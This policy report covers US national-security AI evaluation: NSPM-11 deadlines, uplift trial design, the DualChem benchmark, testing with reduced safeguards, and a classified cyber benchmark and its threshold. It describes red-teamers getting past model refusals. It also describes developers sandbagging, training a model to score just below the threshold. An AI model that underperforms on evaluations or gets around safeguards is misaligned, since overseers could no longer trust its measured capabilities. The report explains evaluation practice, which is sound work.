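The unweighted average is 72%, but weighted by the office's actual work it is 53.5%, so the model misses nearly half of the vehicles. The mix will also change, because an enemy who learns that nets work will buy more of them.

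The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon needs a standardized framework, with shared tasks and metrics for comparing models. If every office writes its own test, nobody can tell whether one office's 85% is better than another's 80%, but a single shared test would fit no office's mission very well. Offices could share scoring rules and software but write their own questions.

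Congress seems to have intended a similar division for the War Department. Under the law, as copied in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a central team must write a standard assessment framework by June 2027. The department must also choose organizations with expertise in particular fields to lead on AI in those fields. It must assess all its "major" AI systems by January 2028.

A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, among other conditions. This excludes a tool that 40 specialists use to pick targets, however serious its mistakes, while an office assistant with 20,000 users could qualify. The department can still choose to assess the targeting tool, and it should, because the number of users is a poor measure of the harm a system can do.

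### What NSPM-11 ordered, and what has appeared

NSPM-11 sets several deadlines that affect evaluation. Counting from 5 June 2026, the 90-day orders were due on 3 September and the 120-day orders on 3 October.

| Order | Due | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A governance policy for AI in national security systems, from OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems | 3 September | Searches turned up no published text |
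| An updated directive on autonomy in weapons, from the Secretary of War | 3 September | Searches turned up no new version |
| A roadmap for computing resources, which should include an AI test range | 3 September | Unclear |
| Standardized TEVV methods, from the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Searches turned up no published text |

The officials may have met these deadlines in secret. The TEVV methods only had to go to two White House officials for review by 3 October, and the White House wants them published only "where appropriate". The test range has no deadline, since Trump asked only for a roadmap that includes a range, subject to funding. The update to the weapons directive was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended tighter definitions.

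The governance policy matters most for affected people, because it could restore some of what they lose when M-25-21 stops applying. Trump asked for it to be as consistent with the civilian rules as possible, "to the extent appropriate". It would be a real check if it carried over the independent review of impact assessments, but not if it carried over only the inventories. Outsiders can't tell which option the government has chosen, or whether it has chosen yet.

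### The argument over replacing NSM-25

Trump's national security memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's, NSM-25, along with its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses needing extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. NSPM-11 does require AI use to comply with the Constitution and the law, and forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias. EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to comply.

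This is a serious loss for testers, because they can't score compliance with a rule like "Don't conduct unlawful surveillance." With a list of banned uses, an auditor can check logs for those uses, and a minimum practice leaves a document the auditor can request. The new governance policy may supply both, but Trump repealed the old framework about three months before the new policy was due.

EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. The wording doesn't remove those protections, and Trump separately requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution, but the wording could affect what testers measure. An agency that checked for false matches only among citizens would learn nothing about its mistakes with permanent residents.

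The administration argues that delay is dangerous too. Its fact sheet calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single vendors. The fact sheet gives no examples of these mandates, but the general point about delay is sound. An analyst who waits six months for permission to use a better model works with a worse one in the meantime, and its mistakes can also get people killed. Trump also requires testing and other security measures for AI throughout the national security agencies and makes commanders responsible for keeping its use lawful. In principle, this is broader than a framework that reserved extra scrutiny for high-impact uses.

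Some outsiders agree with at least part of this. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees NSPM-11 and the executive order Trump signed three days earlier as a move toward caution, because the administration's earlier directives had avoided such restrictions. Klare is comparing the memorandum with Trump's own 2025 policy, which had fewer explicit safeguards, whereas EPIC is comparing it with Biden's framework, which had more.

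Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the administration is treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Nguyen calls the memorandum's four properties a precise standard, but warns that a standard is of little use if nobody can check it, so the government has to build test methods, a test range and a trained workforce. NSPM-11 moves the testing of frontier models, which ran through NIST under Biden, into the national security agencies.

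Leaving the testing to national-security officials has an advantage, since NIST can't easily test a system on secret data it isn't allowed to see. But the same officials are under orders to adopt AI quickly, and a commander who wants a tool soon is a poor judge of whether it was tested well enough. Congress could help by paying for independent evaluation, and Nguyen wants it to write the testing requirements into law so that the next president couldn't simply rescind them.

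Nguyen also points out that no test can settle who decides which uses are lawful. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 prevents a vendor from switching off a system it disapproves of, but it leaves that question open, and Nguyen thinks Congress should decide.

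Others worry most about the pace. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Defense Secretary how the department would manage the risks if the new weapons directive compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. The 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive doesn't require shorter weapons tests, but an official who has to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deployment may well decide that a long test is one of them.

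### A hard case: classification markings

In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools for classifying information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The Air Force developed the system, called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). The first small deployment is due within six months. If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg wants ACME to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, in which an official determines for the first time that information needs protection.

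The Pentagon has good reasons to want help. Hundreds of officials hold this authority, and the Air Force has complained of outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that marking a document too low can expose a plan to an adversary, and marking it too high may keep it from an ally who needs it.

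A simpler assistant might propose a marking for each new document and leave the decision to an official. The archives hold millions of marked documents, but many of the markings are wrong, so they are an unreliable standard for scoring the assistant. If officials had marked 20% of the documents too high and 1% too low, an assistant that copied every old marking, including the mistakes, would score 100%, and a perfect assistant would score 79%. Testers need a panel of experts to mark a fresh sample without seeing the old markings, and they should expect the experts to disagree about some of it.

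Evaluators should also count overclassification and underclassification errors separately. An assistant that marks everything top secret will never expose a plan, but it would worsen the Pentagon's overclassification problem.

NSPM-11's four properties suggest further tests. Testers can check reliability by submitting the same document several times and seeing whether the marking changes. They can check robustness with documents about a new program that resembles nothing in the archives. To check steerability, they can change one rule in the classification guide, for example to release a radar's range but not its frequency, and see whether only the affected markings change. Controllability is the hardest, because correcting a marking doesn't help once an adversary has read the document. That test therefore has to measure whether officials catch a mistake before anyone shares the document.

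Wallin also raised the risk that an adversary could piece together a secret from harmless parts, which scoring documents one at a time misses. A fuel order, a harbor booking and a notice canceling leave might each be safe to release, but together reveal when a ship will sail. Testers can't check every combination, since even 1,000 documents contain about 166 million sets of three. They could instead give a red team everything the assistant would release and see what secrets the team can work out.

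Speed makes all of these mistakes more harmful. If the assistant worked through the whole backlog and wrongly released one page in 10,000, it would expose 14,000 pages. Human officials perhaps make mistakes at a higher rate, but they work slowly enough that somebody may notice a pattern. A sensible pilot would limit how many documents the assistant can handle in a day until testers have measured its error rate.

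### A hard case: one model on both sides of the line

Suppose two offices of the Treasury Department use the same commercial model for translation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses it to translate letters from taxpayers. Treasury's intelligence office uses it on a classified network to translate messages between people who may be evading sanctions. The IRS has to follow OMB's rules, while the intelligence office is subject to NSPM-11 and the standards Congress ordered in section 6603.

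Like VA and SBA, the offices can share general tests of the version they both run, such as how well it translates Farsi. Security test results transfer less well, because the two copies run on different networks and face different attackers.

A translation that works for one office can mislead the other. If someone writes "the thing gets to uncle on Thursday", the model might translate it as "the package will reach my uncle on Thursday". An IRS clerk would probably find that clearer, but an analyst wouldn't see that the writer avoided naming the thing, and might start looking for a relative who doesn't exist. Each office therefore needs its own test questions and its own experts to mark the answers.

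The offices may also want different safeguards. The IRS has no reason to object if the model refuses to translate bomb-making instructions, but the analyst needs them in English. If the vendor supplies a second version with fewer refusals, the old test results are weaker evidence about how it behaves, because the training that reduced refusals may also have changed other behavior.

The biggest difficulty is telling civilian agencies about flaws that national-security agencies find. Suppose the intelligence office discovers that a certain phrase makes the model silently skip the next sentence. The IRS needs to know, since skipping a sentence in a taxpayer's letter could lead to a wrong penalty. But the discovery may be classified, because it would reveal whose messages the office reads. In section 1533, Congress told the War Department to write procedures for using other agencies' assessments,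 but it didn't tell the department to share its own with them. NSPM-11 orders exchanges of data and models among the national security agencies and does not mention civilian offices such as the IRS.

The intelligence office could reproduce the fault with an invented letter, get the example cleared for release, and send it to the IRS and NIST's testing center. That might take weeks. In the meantime, a Treasury official with clearance to see both sets of results could tell the IRS to have people check its translations, without explaining why.

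## Measuring how much a model could help an attacker

Testers have to begin with the attacker and work out what kind of help would matter. A model that can answer many chemistry questions correctly might still not help anyone make a chemical weapon, because the same facts may be in any university library, or only a chemist may be able to follow the model's explanations.

### From a threat to a test

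Suppose a small group with some money and plenty of time but no laboratory experience wants to make a toxic chemical. Testers ask experts to divide the task into steps and judge which step would stop this group today. If the group can find general descriptions of the process but can't work out why an attempt failed, the testers should measure how much the model helps beginners find the fault in a failed experiment, using a harmless substance in place of the toxic one.

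Other attackers face different obstacles. A government weapons program employs chemists who can find the fault themselves, so the same advice would help it little. A criminal hacking gang may have skilled people but too few of them, so testers should measure how many hours of skilled work the model saves the gang.

Some invented figures show why the choice of step matters. Suppose the task has five steps, and the group has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 2% chance of completing the fifth. If the chances are independent, the group succeeds 1.3% of the time. A model that raises the chance of completing one of the easy steps to 99% increases the overall chance of success to only 1.4%, while a model that raises the hard step to 20% increases it to 13%. But a benchmark that covers only the easy steps would rank the first model higher.

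Experts can also be wrong about what stops people. In a 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, AI models did little to help novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that one cause was the models' frequent wrong advice. A more obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. Models from 2026 gave better advice. Novices may still lack the hands-on skill, so this doesn't prove that they would now succeed, but the 2025 result is no longer good evidence that they would fail.

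### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability, meaning what a model can do in a test, is already high in chemistry and biology. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. ("Dual-use" knowledge can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.) Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers believe are more relevant to real-world risk.

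Uplift is the difference in performance between people who use a model and people who don't, so testers can't measure it by questioning the model alone. NAAIMES, the international testing network, describes uplift studies as measuring whether AI meaningfully improves a user's ability to carry out tasks relative to a "status quo". A very capable model gives little uplift if its users could find the same help elsewhere or can't follow its advice.

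Risk also depends on how many people try, whether suppliers or the police stop them, and how many victims a successful attack would have. If ten groups tried over a decade and a model raised each group's chance of success from 1.3% to 13%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from about 0.1 to 1.3. If no group tried, the same uplift would cause no attacks. An uplift study cannot measure how many groups will try, though intelligence agencies may have some idea. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on about 15 years of work in and around biodefense to introduce a paper on how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk.

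An official who reads that a model has "expert-level" knowledge of biology should therefore ask who could use that knowledge, and for what.

### What to compare the model with

The size of an uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. In an invented example, 35% of beginners complete a task when they have the internet and a new model.

| What the comparison group may use | Share who succeed | Uplift from the new model |
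|---|---|---|
| Only what they already know | 5% | 30 points |
| The internet | 20% | 15 points |
| The internet and an older model that anyone can download | 30% | 5 points |

Sources don't all use the same comparison. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains uplift as help beyond a person's "existing knowledge base", which would give 30 points. Under the NAAIMES definition, uplift is 15 points if the status quo is the internet, and 5 if it includes the older model.

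The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs to know what it would add to the tools attackers already have, so 5 points is the relevant figure. But a series of releases could each look acceptable by this measure and still add up to a large increase. If the success rate started at 20% and ten models in a row each added 5 points, it would reach 70%. Evaluators should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI.

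That starting point is getting harder to recreate because search engines now show answers written by AI. Testers have to block those answers or accept that the "internet" group is using AI too.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use in Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on computer-based biology problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three.

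The ratio alone is ambiguous, because "four times as accurate" could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%. An attacker with a 20% success rate may have to try again often enough to get caught, while one with an 80% success rate probably won't. Evaluators should publish both groups' success rates along with the ratio.

The models gave less of an advantage on one benchmark, which tested virology. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for businesses and governments, suggests that this was because everyone had received a key reference paper and so had less need of a model's help.

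The study took place entirely on computers to limit potential harm, so it didn't test whether the novices could use their answers in a laboratory. An official could reasonably conclude that models help novices solve such problems on paper, but not that they make novices four times as likely to produce a weapon.

### Designing an uplift study

CAISSI's draft guidance on this kind of research is NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, so the guidance won't be final before spring. Like NIST's other guidelines, it will be voluntary.

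Researchers usually run uplift studies as randomized controlled trials, like those used to test drugs. They recruit people who resemble the attacker in relevant ways, such as having no laboratory training, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better at the task. Experts then grade the results without knowing who had the model.

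Unlike in most drug trials, participants in the comparison group can get the treatment themselves, by opening an AI app on a phone. If a third of the group does so in the invented example above, its success rate rises from 20% to 25% and the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 10. Testers can reduce the problem by supervising people in a room or recording their screens, but supervising someone who works at home for 13 hours is harder.

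The model may also change during the study if the developer updates it. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects emerging solutions from interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. One is to label each version of the testing setup, so that researchers know what their participants used. Another is to build standard libraries of tasks, so that different teams can compare results obtained months apart. But a task that many studies use is more likely to leak into a model's training data.

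Other limits are harder to remove. Researchers can't recruit terrorists or ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use ordinary people and harmless tasks. Volunteers may give up sooner than a committed attacker, who might spend a year on the task, but they also work in safe conditions with good equipment and no fear of arrest. These differences bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far they cancel out.

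### Why such studies take months

The number of participants a study needs depends mostly on the size of the difference it has to detect. Suppose researchers expect 20% of people to succeed without the model and 35% with it. They want an 80% chance of detecting this difference. They also want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model makes no difference. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

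*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₂ is 0.35, and *p̄* is their average, 0.275. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The numerator is about 3.10 and the denominator is 0.15², or 0.0225, so the researchers need about 138 people in each group, or 276 in total.

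If each of the 276 participants spends 13 hours on the task, they will work for about 3,600 hours in total. If the researchers have 20 supervised desks and each person needs two days, the sessions alone will take 28 working days, or nearly six weeks. Two experts who each spend an hour marking every result will need another 552 hours between them. The researchers must recruit 325 people if 15% drop out. Recruiting and training might take two months and marking another month, so the whole study could easily take more than four months, and by then the developer may well have released a better model.

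Smaller differences take many more participants to detect. Researchers would need nearly 1,400 people in each group to detect the 5-point uplift over the older model, from 30% to 35%. When success is rare, even a large relative increase is hard to detect. A model that raised the success rate from 1% to 3% would triple the number of successful attackers, but a study would need about 770 people in each group to detect the increase reliably.

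A smaller study, with 40 people in each group, would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 35%. If eight people succeeded without the model and 14 with it, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from roughly −4 to +34 points. A headline might read "no significant uplift", although the results would be compatible with the model nearly tripling the success rate. Evaluators should publish the interval so that readers can see how large an uplift the study could not rule out.

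Better ways to save time are to score how far each person gets, which provides more information than pass or fail, and to give each person several short tasks, some with the model and some without. But people may use what they learn from the model in later tasks, and short tasks may leave out the step that stops real attackers. A sensible compromise is to run cheap automated tests on every new model and keep the large trials for models whose scores have risen sharply on that step.

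### DualChem

One new automated test is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and CAISSI signed in February 2025. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. According to Scale's research lead, CAISSI and other government experts helped decide the benchmark's scope and question categories (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*).

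DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected them, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize from their wording. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, so a chemist might ask them in the same words for a good or bad purpose.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, FedScoop reports. The models' judgments of how serious a question was also varied widely compared with the experts'. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dual-use. Sehwag's team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

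The paper behind DualChem has "Measuring LLM Uplift" in its title, and Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an evaluation measured and which claims the result supports. DualChem measures whether a model answers a question, whether the answer is right, and how risky the model considers the question. As described, the test doesn't compare novices working with a model to novices working without one, so it measures knowledge and refusals more directly than uplift.

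A model's knowledge is still some evidence of uplift. If it correctly answers a question that novices can't answer with a search engine, it could probably help them. But a novice who gets ten answers from a model that is 67% accurate will get about three wrong ones and may not know which. If a task needs all ten, the chance that they are all right is only about 2%, assuming the errors are independent. A trained chemist might spot the mistakes and get much more out of the same model. DualChem can't measure this difference between users, but a trial with people could.

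The refusal results are also hard to interpret. A model that flags a question as dual-use and still answers it might have failed, or it might have chosen correctly because most people who ask are students. A model that refused all 600 questions would look very safe but be useless to chemists. Sehwag acknowledges that agencies would have to balance safeguards against benefits. To do that, they need to know how likely each question is to come from an attacker and how much the answer would help one, but the test measures neither.

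Readers of an accuracy score should also check how the scorers counted refusals. If refusals counted as wrong answers, a model that scored 50% may have known every answer and refused half the questions, or answered every question and got half wrong. The first model would be much more dangerous if somebody found a way around the refusals.

### Testing with safeguards reduced

Evaluators ask developers for versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, mainly because a refusal hides what the model can do. Attackers may find prompts that get past the refusals, steal a copy of the model and retrain it, or wait for the developer to loosen the rules. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone with enough skill can try to train the refusals away.

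Evaluators also need to test the finished version, because its safeguards protect people if they hold. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hazardous tasks without safeguards and 3% with them. If testers who spend a week trying to get around the safeguards raise the 3% to 50%, the safeguards mostly just delay an attacker by a week. If the testers raise it only to 5%, the safeguards are blocking most of the hazardous help the model could give, and the developer needs to make sure nobody removes them. An afternoon spent testing only the finished version would have produced the same 3% in both cases.

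The safeguards in the biology study were of the first kind, or perhaps weaker. Nearly 90% of participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use in Silico Biology Tasks* reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. The participants were volunteers without special training, so determined attackers would presumably find it no harder.

### Weak elicitation

Even a model without safeguards may do badly on a test because the testers didn't use it well. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance, for example by improving the prompts, adding tools, allowing more computing time or training the model further. If they put in too little effort, they may report that a model can't do something that a more patient attacker will get it to do.

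The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a security problem 10% of the time. A tester who tries once will most likely see it fail, but an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65. In computer security, an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, so failures may barely set the attacker back. In chemistry, each failure may use up materials and draw attention, so a test with a single attempt may be more realistic.

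In the biology study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants had not got the best out of the models. People with more practice might have gained more. Scale AI also notes that the advantage of having a model often grew as participants spent longer on a task. A study with a two-hour limit would therefore understate how much a model could help someone with months to spend.

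As with red-teaming, a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. Testers can strengthen the evidence by increasing the effort in stages. Suppose a model solves 12% of tasks with a computing budget of $10 per task, 21% with $100 and 33% with $1,000. The score is still rising, so testers can't tell where it would stop. If the three scores were 12%, 13% and 13%, a larger budget probably wouldn't help, though a better prompt or tool still might.

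Developers can fairly object that testers who remove every safeguard and spend without limit will make almost any model look dangerous. A lone novice can't do what a government laboratory can, so testers can match their effort to the attacker they named at the start. For a novice, they might use the public version with a $100 budget. For a hostile state, they should assume expert users, a very large budget and possibly a stolen copy of the model. They should report both results with the effort behind each, and let officials decide which attacker worries them more.

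### The developer agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI depends on developers for much of this because it can't remove the safeguards from a private company's model on its own. On 5 May 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, so it now works with five developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

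The agreements give the center access to models before and after release and support testing in classified environments. NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can't assume they will always get one. By the date of the announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

It is very unlikely that many of these were full uplift studies. At 276 people per model, 40 studies would need about 11,000 participants, and a developer won't readily delay a release for four months. Few of the results are public, so outsiders can't check how good the evaluations were. All four 2026 model evaluations on NIST's list of CAISI news are about Chinese models. A developer can still use an unpublished result to fix a problem before release.

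CAISSI's staff also need help to judge what they find. A software engineer may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about nuclear material is correct, and even a physicist may not know whether it would help an attacker. In November 2024, the center set up a group of government experts to work on such questions, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

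- the Defense Department, including its chief AI office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. They can also take part in CAISI's evaluations of particular models and regularly give the center feedback.

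In principle, this brings together the people needed to turn knowledge about attackers into a test. An intelligence officer may know which groups are trying to get a weapon, a laboratory scientist may know what is stopping them, and CAISI knows how to test a model. But some of what the officer and the scientist know may be classified, so they can't put it into a benchmark for a company to run. The NSA and other agencies are handling part of this problem separately, with a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities.

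### Joint testing with Britain

The US center has also worked with its British counterpart since the two were called AI safety institutes. They agreed to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In December 2024, UK AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that the two institutes had carried out together before the model's release.

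UK AISI and CAISI were still testing together in July 2026, when they examined the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can develop a complete, working exploit for a known software flaw. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes margins of error for the scores on this benchmark. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

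This difference in capability doesn't show how much either kind of model would help a particular attacker. An attacker who can already write exploits might gain little from a model that solves a third of the problems, while a novice might gain a lot. Part of the gap could also be due to elicitation, if the testers knew the US models better and had tools that suited those models.

A second institute can help check for weak elicitation. If the British team gets about the same score with its own prompts and tools, weak elicitation is a less likely explanation. If its score is 20 points higher, the American team has probably missed something. This works only if the two teams choose their methods separately before discussing them, because a shared testing setup would give both the same blind spots. The American center has the most to gain from this check, since its budget is about an eighth of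 the British institute's.

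## Classified benchmarks and the "covered frontier model" threshold

The government can get access to unreleased models through CAISI's agreements with developers and through a separate program that Trump ordered in June 2026 for models with strong hacking abilities. Security agencies play the main part in that program. Officials measure hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and developers whose models exceed a threshold can volunteer to give the government early access. The White House has not published the program's rules, so some companies can't tell whether it applies to them.

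### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump gave three officials until 1 August 2026 to build the program: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director), and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the head of CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks). They had to consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director, but NIST doesn't lead any of the work.

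According to the text in the Federal Register, the program should work like this:

1. The officials build and maintain a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. They determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers, among others.
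3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An electricity company, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers can use the same model.

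Trump's wording is unclear about what the NSA's director decides. The words "such a determination" follow a phrase about the threshold, so they may mean only that the director sets the threshold. Most commentators assume that the director also decides whether each model exceeds it.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Neither period is long enough for a large uplift trial, which can easily take more than four months, so the testers will have to rely mainly on automated tests and red-teaming.

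The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help a novice make a toxin would not be covered under the order, though CAISI could still test it.

The section ends with the clause disclaiming any mandatory license. The administration gave up little by including it, because an executive order alone could not have required companies to get licenses. The clause also applies only to "this section", so it doesn't limit what officials may do under other laws. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as continuing the administration's preference for broad executive discretion.

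### Four things to keep secret or publish

People who argue about whether the benchmark should be secret may be talking about the test items, the threshold, the results or the procedure. The government could publish any of these without the others. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 100 software flaws for the model to exploit | Classified, as part of the benchmarking process |
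| Threshold | A model is covered if it exploits 60 of them | Classified, according to Axios |
| Results | A model exploited 71 of them | Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Procedure | Whom to contact, how long an answer takes, how to appeal | Not classified under the order, but unpublished |

Driving tests are similar in that examiners keep the exact questions secret but publish the pass mark, explain how to book a test, and tell each driver the result.

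### The August framework

The procedure is part of the "voluntary framework" that Trump told officials to design with developers. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Trump had classified the benchmark but not the framework, so outsiders expected to see the details. But a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

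The next day, officials went over the framework with invited companies. What outsiders know about it comes mostly from people who heard about that meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that:

- a covered model must be closed (the developer keeps its weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks;
- the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk";
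- it excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release;
- during the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them;
- officials from several agencies carry out the review.

This definition doesn't match the order's, which depends on whether a model exceeds a cyber threshold. An open model could do that as easily as a closed one. The NSA may use the threshold to decide whether a closed model is a national security risk, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

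Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testers can then examine the safeguards that the public version will have, but at a stage when a serious flaw is hard to fix. The developer's staff may also have used the model for months before testing begins. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's employees, in which case the limit would at least pause their use of the model for 30 days.

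Holding several companies' unreleased models is a risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, so strict storage rules make sense. The government could also describe such rules publicly without helping anyone steal the models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. They accepted that he might need to withhold some portions but wanted him to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October how much industry had influenced the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and The Information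 reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

### The argument for a classified benchmark

Trump did not explain in the order why the benchmark should be classified. One likely reason is that developers could train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores a poor measure of the models' abilities. That is a good reason to hide the tasks, but testers can do so without classifying them, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation. Classification is easier to justify if a task uses a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

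Hiding the threshold needs a different justification. Developers usually want a high benchmark score, but here they may want a low one because a covered model could face a month's delay. If developers knew the threshold was 60%, one could train its model to fail a few more tasks and score 58%, a practice evaluators call sandbagging. This risk is limited because the program is voluntary, and a developer can avoid the review more simply by not submitting the model.

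Publishing the results might also reveal weaknesses. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Similarly, if the NSA named a model that could break into a certain brand of water-pump controller, attackers would learn which model to use and what to attack.

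However, the NSA could leave out the brand. Knowing that a model is above the threshold, an attacker would learn little that they couldn't learn by using it for an afternoon. CAISI and UK AISI published cyber scores for Kimi K3 in July, and those scores can't themselves be used in an attack. Defenders also lose information when results are secret. Hickok points out that many security professionals at companies providing critical infrastructure won't have access to them. A hospital's security chief, for example, has to decide whether to install a software update tonight or next month, and that depends on how quickly the latest models can turn a known flaw into an attack. Trump separately ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, which may help the hospital with particular flaws but won't necessarily tell it what models can do.

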